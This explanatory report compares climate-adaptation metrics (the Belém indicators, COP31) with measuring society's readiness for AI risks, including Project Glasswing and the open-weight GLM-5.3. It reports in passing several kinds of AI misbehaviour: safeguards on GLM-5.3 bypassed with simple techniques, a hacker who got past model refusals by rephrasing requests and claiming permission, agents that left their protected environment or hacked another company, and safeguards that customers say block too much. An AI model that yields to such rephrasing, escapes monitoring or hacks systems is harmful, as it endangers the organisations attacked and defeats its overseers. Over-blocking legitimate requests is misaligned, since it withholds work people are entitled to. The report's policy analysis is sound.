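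Sometimes the outcome of adaptation is clear anyway. The Bhola cyclone of 1970 killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. Cyclone Sidr, another very severe storm, killed about 3,400 there in 2007, after the country had built shelters and trained volunteers to spread warnings. Differences between the storms can hardly explain such a large fall in deaths. Few adaptation projects have evidence nearly as strong.

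### From Paris to the Belém indicators

The Paris Agreement set a Global Goal on Adaptation without a numerical target or deadline. Governments didn't begin a two-year programme to define the goal until 2021. According to TMG's *What COP30 means for Adaptation under the Paris Agreement*, they agreed on a structure at COP27 in 2022 and adopted the UAE Framework for Global Climate Resilience at COP28 in Dubai a year later.

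Seven of the framework's eleven targets cover water, food, health, ecosystems, infrastructure, livelihoods and cultural heritage. The other four cover the stages of adaptation policy: assessing risks, planning, carrying out the plans and monitoring the results. The first seven are vague. On water, for instance, countries should aim at "significantly reducing" scarcity caused by climate change, but the target doesn't specify an amount. Some of the policy targets are much easier to check, such as the one for every country to have a national adaptation plan by 2030, but a country can meet that target without protecting anyone.

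COP28 also started two years of work on indicators, the quantities that would show progress towards the targets. Governments and organisations put forward more than 9,000 candidates. A group of 78 experts removed overlaps and looked for indicators that had usable data and a clear connection to a target. They cut the list to 490 by May 2025 and to 100 by September.

At COP30 in Belém two months later, negotiators cut the list to 59 indicators and rewrote some of them. African countries had wanted two more years to work on the indicators. They objected in particular to measuring how much poor countries spend on adaptation from their own budgets, since this could draw attention away from what donors owe. IISD's *COP 30 Outcome* describes how this technical work got mixed up with the talks on adaptation finance, and concludes that the summit failed to produce a coherent set of indicators.

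Panama, Uruguay and several other countries complained in the closing session that the chair had brought down the gavel on the adoption while they were signalling to object, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025). They also said the final indicators erased two years of technical work. After a suspension of more than an hour, the COP president regretted that nobody had told him about the objections, but the secretariat confirmed that the decisions stood.

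The Brazilian presidency's COP30 website describes 59 "voluntary, non-prescriptive" indicators covering every sector, along with finance, technology and training. But according to Third World Network, the decision left gaps for later work, including parts of the targets that the indicators don't fully cover.

Countries were able to agree because the indicators are voluntary, but that also makes a global total unlikely. If 40 countries report on water and a different 40 report on health, nobody can calculate a world figure for either. Countries can also leave out any indicator that makes them look bad.

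### What COP31 decided

Governments failed to agree on an overall pact in Antalya, but they adopted a separate decision on the Global Goal on Adaptation. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, they approved further work by a technical task force, which will use the results of countries' voluntary tests to improve the Belém indicators. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, consider this decision and several others weak, and blame resistance from developed countries.

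Testing the indicators is at each country's discretion. *Parties clash over adaptation finance* (Hong, 2026) explains that countries may use them where they find them relevant in national plans and reports to the UN. The main dispute at the talks was again about money. Developing countries wanted a baseline and a schedule for tripling adaptation finance, while developed countries proposed no text on the subject.

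Much of the task force's work will be on metadata, the definitions that make one country's figure comparable with another's. For an indicator of the share of people whom flood warnings reach, one country might count everyone with a mobile phone, while another counts only people who received a message in the last test. In March, C2ES's *Next Steps for the Belem Adaptation Indicators* (2026) listed missing metadata and reporting methods among the gaps. UNFCCC's *Global goal on adaptation* (2026), a draft from three days before the summit ended, shows that negotiators were considering a factsheet for each of the 59 indicators and a list of steps for those that had no method.

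*Unpacking the Belém decision on the Global Goal on Adaptation (GGA)*, an OECD paper, looks at how countries could test the indicators in the second of the transparency reports they submit to the UN every two years. The second reports are due on 31 December 2026, so a country that reports on time will have to use the indicators before the task force has explained them.

Before the summit, Hindustan Times' *At stake this COP31* (2026) warned that a full count of how the world is adapting could slip to 2033 if countries failed to launch the task force. Countries have since approved it. Governments review progress under the Paris Agreement every five years in a "global stocktake", with the next due in 2028 and the one after that in 2033. If the task force finishes late, or few countries collect the data, the 2028 stocktake will still lack a full count.

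### What independent reviews have found

Researchers have tried to assess adaptation without waiting for official indicators. The largest attempt is *A systematic global stocktake of evidence on human adaptation to climate change*, which Lea Berrang-Ford and colleagues published in 2021. A network of 126 researchers used machine learning to screen more than 48,000 articles and kept 1,682 that described adaptation people had carried out. The IPCC relied on this review for its evidence about limits to adaptation.

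Most of the adaptation the review found was local, fragmented and incremental. A typical response might be a farmer sowing a different crop variety, rather than a region changing how it makes its living. The researchers found negligible evidence that any of this had reduced risk, but few of the studies had tried to measure that, so the measures may still have reduced it. The review also can't show how much adaptation is happening worldwide, because academics don't choose the places they study at random.

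In 2023, Jan Petzold and colleagues used the same articles to find out who was adapting. Individuals and households appeared most often as the people carrying out adaptation, while governments appeared most often as planners. A count of government programmes would therefore miss much of what people do for themselves.

In the same year, Alexandre Magnan and colleagues instead asked experts to score 61 coastal places on matters such as planning, action and reduced risk. They concluded that these places were about halfway to what adaptation could achieve. Expert scores can combine evidence that has no common unit, but another group of experts might have a different idea of how much is achievable.

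Adaptation plans are far easier to find than evidence of their results. UNEP's 2025 gap report counted 172 countries with at least one national adaptation policy, strategy or plan, though in 36 of them all of these documents were at least a decade old. Countries had also reported more than 1,600 adaptation measures to the UN, but few described what those measures had achieved.

Even the number of plans depends on what counts as a plan. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), the pact that governments rejected at COP31, commends 96 countries for submitting national adaptation plans. That is little more than half of UNEP's figure, because it excludes unsubmitted plans and other kinds of policy. In an earlier draft, the presidency acknowledged that countries still had to act on their priorities.

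### Benchmarks for AI, but not for society

AI developers measure capabilities with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks for models to attempt. Benchmark scores aren't much like tonnes of emissions, because nobody can add a model's programming score to its virology score. The nearest equivalent of a tonne is the amount of computing used to train a model. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that a regulator can check in much the same way for every company. But training methods improve, so a later model may be just as dangerous with fewer operations.

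Measuring society's readiness is harder. Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the harm from a given level of diffusion, so a good measure would have to separate better protection from changes in the threat. If a bank loses less money to voice-cloning scams, its clerks may have become more careful, or the criminals may have moved to another bank. Losses could also rise while protection improves, because there are more attacks.

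**Incident databases.** The AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, collects reports of harm involving AI, mostly from the news. The OECD runs a similar monitor that searches the news automatically. Both help spot new kinds of harm, such as the first frauds with cloned voices. But they show trends poorly, because the count rises when journalists take more interest in AI or when more people use it. They also miss losses that companies don't disclose and attacks that defences stopped. A country with an active press can look more vulnerable than one where few incidents are reported.

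**Legal duties to report.** California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours. These laws can reveal events that journalists would not hear about, but they define an incident narrowly. California's definition covers deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, and catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. If an AI agent escapes and hurts nobody, the event counts only if the agent deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

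Many near misses would therefore go unreported, as would ordinary frauds, however many victims they had in total. Developers also can't report what they haven't noticed. Because these reports come from developers, they reveal little about how well a hospital or a water company coped. A year without reports could result from good safeguards, poor monitoring or luck.

**Patching times.** When a software company finds a security flaw, it issues a patch, and its customers are exposed until they install it. This delay is a promising measure because we can compare it directly with the speed of attackers. Verizon's annual study of data breaches found in 2024 that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that criminals were known to exploit. The security company Mandiant found that in 2023 attackers started exploiting a flaw an average of five days after its patch came out. The samples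 differ, but the gap is too large to dismiss, and AI that writes attacks faster would widen it.

A median patching time can hide the places most at risk. If 90 hospitals install a patch in three days and 10 take 200 days, the median is three days, but attackers who are ready on day five will still find 10 unpatched hospitals. The median also leaves out old equipment that no longer gets patches, and it doesn't measure how well a society has adapted to job loss or engineered viruses. Fast updates can also do harm, as in 2024, when a CrowdStrike update spread quickly and crashed the computers that installed it.

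**Preparedness exercises.** An exercise can reveal that two agencies each expect the other to act. In June 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA brought together more than 50 specialists from government and industry to rehearse their response to an AI security incident. But counting exercises doesn't measure whether anyone acts on what participants learn. Britain rehearsed an influenza pandemic in 2016, in Exercise Cygnus, and concluded that its preparations would not be sufficient for a severe one. By June 2020, several months into the COVID-19 pandemic, officials had completed only eight of the exercise's 22 recommendations.

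Several indexes rank countries on AI, but the best known don't measure adaptation to its risks. Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index measures how well governments can use AI in public services. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index covers digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation, and mainly measures whether an economy can benefit from AI. A country could score well on both even if its hospitals had no working backups. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies instead of countries.

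The Global Health Security Index shows how hard it is to measure a society's readiness. Published in October 2019, it scored 195 countries on their readiness for epidemics and ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second. Both then had more COVID-19 deaths per person than many countries ranked far below them. The index relied heavily on public documents, such as laws and plans, and it couldn't predict how political leaders would behave.

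In 2023, however, Jorge Ledesma and colleagues adjusted the death figures for unreported deaths and for the age of each population, and found that countries with higher scores on the index had fewer excess deaths. Poor countries had looked better than they were because many of their deaths went unreported and because their populations were younger, and young people were less likely to die of the disease. Anyone who tested an AI resilience index against recorded incidents would have to make similar corrections.

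### Rewarding plans or protection

A poor indicator does damage once money or reputation depends on it. Suppose a government gives $100,000 to every hospital that has a written plan for AI-assisted cyberattacks. One hospital pays a consultant $10,000 for a plan and never opens it. Another spends $80,000 on backups and practises restoring its systems every three months, but has no document in the required format. The official figures improve, but only the first hospital gets the money, so the second has a good reason to hire the consultant the next year.

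The alternative is to test the protection itself. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested DNA screening by ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. Many suppliers had a screening policy, so a survey of policies would have been much more reassuring. The test shows that disguised orders could get through. It doesn't show that a terrorist would have succeeded as easily, because the fragments were legal to sell and the orders came from a real organisation.

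Other AI defences allow the same kind of test:

| Danger | A measure that rewards plans | A measure closer to protection |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on a hospital | The hospital has a response plan | Hours needed to restore a randomly chosen system from backups |
| Fraud with cloned voices | Staff have completed a course | Share of staged calls that staff refuse |
| Engineered virus | Suppliers have a screening policy | Share of disguised orders that suppliers catch |
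| Dependence on AI in government | The agency has an official in charge of AI risk | Days the agency can run essential services without AI |

Organisations can cheat on these tests as well. A bank that knows the date of the staged calls will tell its clerks to be careful that week, so the tester should keep the date secret. Tests also go out of date. If staff refuse 95% of staged calls made with last year's voice software, that is weak evidence of how they would handle calls made with this year's. But if the tester keeps upgrading the software, a lower score could mean either that staff have become less careful or that the fakes have improved. Repeating some of the old calls alongside the new ones would show which. If staff still refuse 95% of the old calls but only 70% of the new ones, the fakes have improved and the bank needs another way to check who is calling.

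None of these tests works for a permanent loss of control, because nobody can stage one safely. The closest substitute is to test for the steps that would come before it, for example by measuring how long a company takes to notice an agent that has left its protected environment. A company could release a harmless test agent without warning its monitoring staff and time their response. According to the nonprofits suing OpenAI, the company took days to notice a real case in July.

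## How far AI resembles climate change

AI policymakers could copy many things from climate policy, including readiness tests. Whether they should also copy its acceptance of adaptation depends on how alike the two problems are. *Notes from the other existential risk*, a newsletter essay by a writer who has spent most of a career on climate change, warns people in AI safety not to treat adaptation as surrender. Its reasoning is that climate policy lost years by neglecting adaptation, and that AI policy would be making the same mistake if it did so too, because AI resembles climate change in the ways that made the neglect a mistake.

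The claimed resemblance can be broken down into five premises:

1. Some harm is already committed, so prevention alone can't be enough.
2. The harm arrives slowly enough for people to learn how to handle it.
3. The hazard does not react to defences, so a good defence stays good.
4. People understand what causes the harm, so they know what to prepare for.
5. Those who have to adapt have the means to do it.

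The premises on this list don't fully hold even for climate change. Local forecasts are poor, and the countries that most need sea walls often can't pay for them. A premise that fails for AI also doesn't always count against adaptation, because it may weaken the case for restriction just as much.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. It found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company did not release the model to the public because it still had to develop safeguards against the most dangerous uses, and it expected other developers to have similar models before long. It gave access to companies such as Apple, Google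 and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a comparable tool. It also provided up to $100 million in credits for this work.

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview and starts Project Glasswing |
| 2 June | It adds about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers |
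| 9 June | It releases Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards, to the public, and gives Glasswing members Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | After a US government order, it switches off both new models |
| 1 July | It begins to restore access |
| Late August | The Chinese company Z.ai releases the weights of GLM-5.3, which is also strong at hacking |

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic believed its new guardrails made Fable 5 safe enough for the public. According to SecurityWeek, Fable 5 passes requests that touch on cybersecurity or biology to a weaker model.

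Restriction therefore gave defenders nine weeks before the public could use a safeguarded model of this class, and nearly five months before anyone could download a similar one. In early June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months, and GLM-5.3 appeared less than three months later.

It is unclear how similar GLM-5.3 is to Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, describe GLM-5.3 as able to build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview can. They bypassed its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests with simple techniques that failed against Claude models. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of 6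 to 7 months earlier. Six to seven months before late August is January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so Z.ai may not have caught up completely.

The value of a head start also depends on how quickly defenders can use it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws and that programmers can fix 100 a month. If they have a five-month head start, 500 flaws will remain when attackers get a similar model. Programmers could fix all 1,000 in time if either the head start or the rate of repair doubled.

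### What the head start was worth

Some people suspected that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It distinguishes between two things an attacker needs to do, finding a flaw and writing an exploit, which is a way of using the flaw to break into or damage a system.

Mythos Preview was a large advance in writing exploits. It was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (plausible range 3 to 13 months) on an Epoch AI index that combines about fifteen benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead.

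The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. In May, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 262% above their 2025 baseline. But they were probably spending far more on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, widely used software for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools.

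Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws came mainly from raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws mattered. Later figures in Garrity (2026), *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, cast some doubt on its judgement. Of the flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had assessed, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. This shows that Claude overstates severity, though earlier models may have been worse.

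If Epoch AI is right, withholding Mythos Preview was a better trade-off than it appears from the counts of flaws, because it denied attackers the skill in which the model had improved most, while defenders outside the project could do much of their searching with models already on sale. The security expert Bruce Schneier is harsher in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, where he denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models and complains that Anthropic has released too little detail for outsiders to check.

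Nobody can know what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model openly in April. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early October that the world would have been more or less fine, because GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month with little visible damage. By the end of October, programmers had disclosed so many critical flaws that people were calling the month "Black October". Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* but admitted he was nervous about it. His original evidence was ambiguous, because a quiet September could mean either that the restriction had been unnecessary or that defenders had used the extra months well.

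### Harm that is already committed

Much of the carbon dioxide that people emit stays in the air for centuries, so past emissions commit people to a warmer world. Released model weights are similar because nobody can recall them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists what developers permanently give up when they publish weights, including the power to monitor use, ban users and withdraw the model.

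A company can withdraw a model that runs only on computers it controls. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched both off for everyone to be sure of complying. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government seemed worried about a way around the safeguards. The demonstration Anthropic saw had found only a few minor flaws, all previously known. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* reports that the government later lifted the ban. Legitimate users, including defenders who had just received Mythos 5, lost access for more than two weeks. But Anthropic was at least able to carry out the order, and no government could cut off access to GLM-5.3 in the same way.

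The premise therefore holds for capabilities already in public models, and the parallel with climate is close. Past emissions have determined much of the warming, but flood damage also depends on sea walls. A released model likewise keeps its ability to hack, but the damage it does depends on how many software flaws people have left unrepaired. For capabilities that only a few companies have, the premise is a prediction about what those companies and their rivals will do.

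### Time to learn

Warming takes decades, while AI capabilities change within months. In November 2025 AISI estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, which is nearly threefold growth in a year. By February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, which is nearly sixfold growth in a year. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that rate.

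Capabilities also spread quickly. AISI found in July that the best models with public weights trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months on hacking tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the average lag across general capabilities was 4 months in the first part of 2026. Hospitals with old equipment therefore have little time to prepare.

Rapid change brings quicker feedback. A bank learns within weeks whether a new check stops fraud, whereas a town may wait thirty years for a flood to test its wall. But people don't always act on what they learn. The newsletter essay argues that neither Hurricane Sandy in 2012 nor Pakistan's floods in 2022 led to changes proportionate to the problem. It predicts that the shock of July's incident, in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company, will fade unless a political movement keeps up the pressure. Climate history is less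 discouraging, since Hurricane Katrina seems to have helped adaptation gain acceptance, although that took years.

Society can't rely on learning from one hacking disaster before the next, so it has to prepare in advance. Restrictions that delay a capability by even a few months are also worth more than they would be against a hazard that develops slowly.

### Attackers who adapt

Repairing software can briefly help attackers, who can study the published fix to work out what the flaw was, whereas building a sea wall doesn't make the next storm stronger. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this on Firefox, Mozilla's web browser, which has about 200 million users. They gave an AI model, GLM-5.3, fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. With $1,000 of computing, the model produced a web page that could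 read files on the computer of anyone who opened it.

Lambert points out that a real attacker would still have to get people to visit the page, so a working exploit is only one step towards harm. But the experiment shows that fixing bugs faster isn't enough if the fixes take weeks to reach users. Mozilla would also have to deliver them sooner, and attackers may then look for another weak point. Defending against people requires continual spending, so it resembles running an air conditioner more than building a wall.

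Attackers adapt to restrictions too. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a low-skilled hacker in Ethiopia who broke into at least 14 companies using two older models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Over more than 1,000 sessions, the models flagged ten violations of their rules. Each time, the hacker phrased the request less aggressively, insisted that he had permission, and got what he wanted. Uren concludes that keeping dangerous models from criminals is an unwinnable battle and governments should prepare for everyone to have a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

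His example shows only that safeguards often fail on models that anyone can use. The hacker never had Mythos Preview, so the example isn't evidence that withholding a model fails.

A paper from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), calls dangers like these "reactive" risks. When a technology or its operators may respond to rules by getting around them, the paper recommends that regulators try to prevent the risk but also plan to live with some of it. It also proposes reviewing rules regularly, because regulators know little about a new technology at first and the technology keeps changing. This argument for combining prevention with adaptation doesn't depend on the climate analogy, since the climate system doesn't react to rules.

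### Agreement about causes

In *After Paris*, Jared Perlo (2025), an AI policy researcher, compares the climate conferences with the series of international AI summits. Perlo notes that by 2001 scientists overwhelmingly agreed that people were causing climate change. There is no similar agreement about the risks of AI. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent computer scientist, considers AI a potential threat to humanity's existence, while Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called such claims "complete B.S."

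Perlo doesn't accept this as a reason to wait. Governments held the first climate conference in 1995, before the consensus was strong, and agreed to work towards binding targets. An essay in Resources, the magazine of the research organisation Resources for the Future, cites a related argument by the economist Martin Weitzman that even a small chance of climate catastrophe justifies a strong policy to reduce it.

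These are good arguments for acting, but they are little help in choosing defences. Poor understanding hampers adaptation more than it hampers prevention, as with uncertain rainfall forecasts.

*To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* (2023) says that warming is objectively measurable, while AI's capabilities and risks are not. For example, some people argued that Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5, but Epoch AI found that part of their evidence came from an early version. The version that Glasswing members received was much stronger.

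People also understand the causes of some AI dangers better than those of others. Programmers know what a software flaw is and how to repair it, so they can prepare for better hacking tools without knowing what AI will be like in ten years. Nobody knows as much about when an AI system would escape human control.

### Who has the means

Glasswing gave far more help with finding flaws than with repairing them. Mozilla, which has paid staff, fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. But volunteers often maintain the open-source software that much of the internet runs on. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some asked the company to slow down because they couldn't keep up. It was still early, since maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public.

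About three months later, Garrity, who works for a company that sells data on software flaws, counted 26,153 findings in Anthropic's records, of which 202 were marked as fixed. Anthropic's own dashboard listed 421 fixes, which is still under 2% of the findings. Most of the findings had not yet reached any maintainer, because people had to check them first. Some may turn out to be false alarms or too minor to matter.

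The project's budget shows the same imbalance. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for its model but $4 million in cash to open-source organisations, although their main shortage was people. Climate adaptation has a similar problem when a donor lends a country money for a sea wall it can't afford to maintain.

Unlike carbon dioxide, AI can provide some of the defences against itself. Fossil fuels have supplied energy and wealth for adaptation, but more carbon dioxide in the air doesn't help anyone build a sea wall. Anthropic sells a tool that searches a company's code for flaws and suggests repairs. In its first three weeks, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws, much faster than the volunteers patched theirs, largely because the customers were working on their own code. Even GLM-5.3 can help defenders, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. As AI gets better at writing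 and checking repairs, the shortage of people to do that work will matter less, though defenders may come to depend on a few AI developers.

### Few developers, many copies

Greenhouse gases come from billions of cars, farms, boilers and factories. The newsletter essay says that only a handful of frontier AI companies and a dozen or two states matter for AI, and suggests that this may make AI easier to manage than climate change. Perlo likewise doubts that India, Russia or Brazil will ever matter as much for AI as they do for emissions.

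This is true only of the most advanced capabilities. Older ones become widely available and much cheaper. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's models from the previous winter, and $1.19 with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

A partial agreement is also much more useful for emissions than for AI models, unless the companies that join are far ahead of the rest. The planet warms less when nine countries cut their emissions, even if a tenth refuses, but a single company can give everyone a capability that nine others have withheld by publishing it. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 because of its hacking ability, but only by two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

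It may also be harder to persuade people to restrain AI than to restrain fossil fuel use. The newsletter essay remarks that nobody ever claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer, which understates the benefits of fuels that brought light and heat to billions of people. A more important difference is that solar panels can produce the same electricity as coal without the emissions, while a model uses the same ability to find a flaw whether the user wants to repair it or exploit it. Fable 5's safeguards are meant to separate the two uses, and some customers complain that they block too much.

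According to the 2023 essay, safe AI will probably never become cheaper than unsafe AI, whereas clean energy has begun to undercut coal, so limits on nuclear weapons may be a better model in this respect. But the essay also predicts that AI safety will cost a trivial amount compared with the trillions of dollars needed to rebuild the energy system.

### Workers and hackers

The analogy is closer for some AI harms than for others. Job loss, for example, resembles warming more than hacking does.

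| | Warming | AI-assisted hacking | Job loss to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is some harm committed? | Yes, by past emissions | Yes, where weights are public | Partly, since employers can keep using existing models |
| How long do people have to learn? | Decades | Months | Perhaps years, if organisations change slowly |
| Does the hazard react to defences? | No | Yes, attackers look for ways around them | Somewhat, since employers respond to taxes and labour laws |
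| Do people understand the causes? | Well for the planet, less well for one town | Fairly well | Economists disagree about how many jobs are at risk |
| Who lacks the means to adapt? | Poor countries | Volunteer maintainers, small hospitals | Most workers who would need retraining |

The *Resources* essay compares AI to climate change in terms of both catastrophic risk and job losses, but recommends different responses to each. It calls AI "climate change on steroids" because the risks are global and possibly irreversible, but could arrive within years. For catastrophic risks, it proposes that Congress limit what companies may release. For workers, it draws on research into coal, oil and gas communities and recommends adaptation, such as wage insurance, wider health coverage and training for growing industries.

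The essay also warns that good advice may go unused. Economists have recommended a carbon price for decades, but the United States still has no federal one. Proposals to support displaced workers could also be ignored. Even if Congress pays for it, a programme that retrains accountants as programmers will fail if AI takes over programming before they finish the course.
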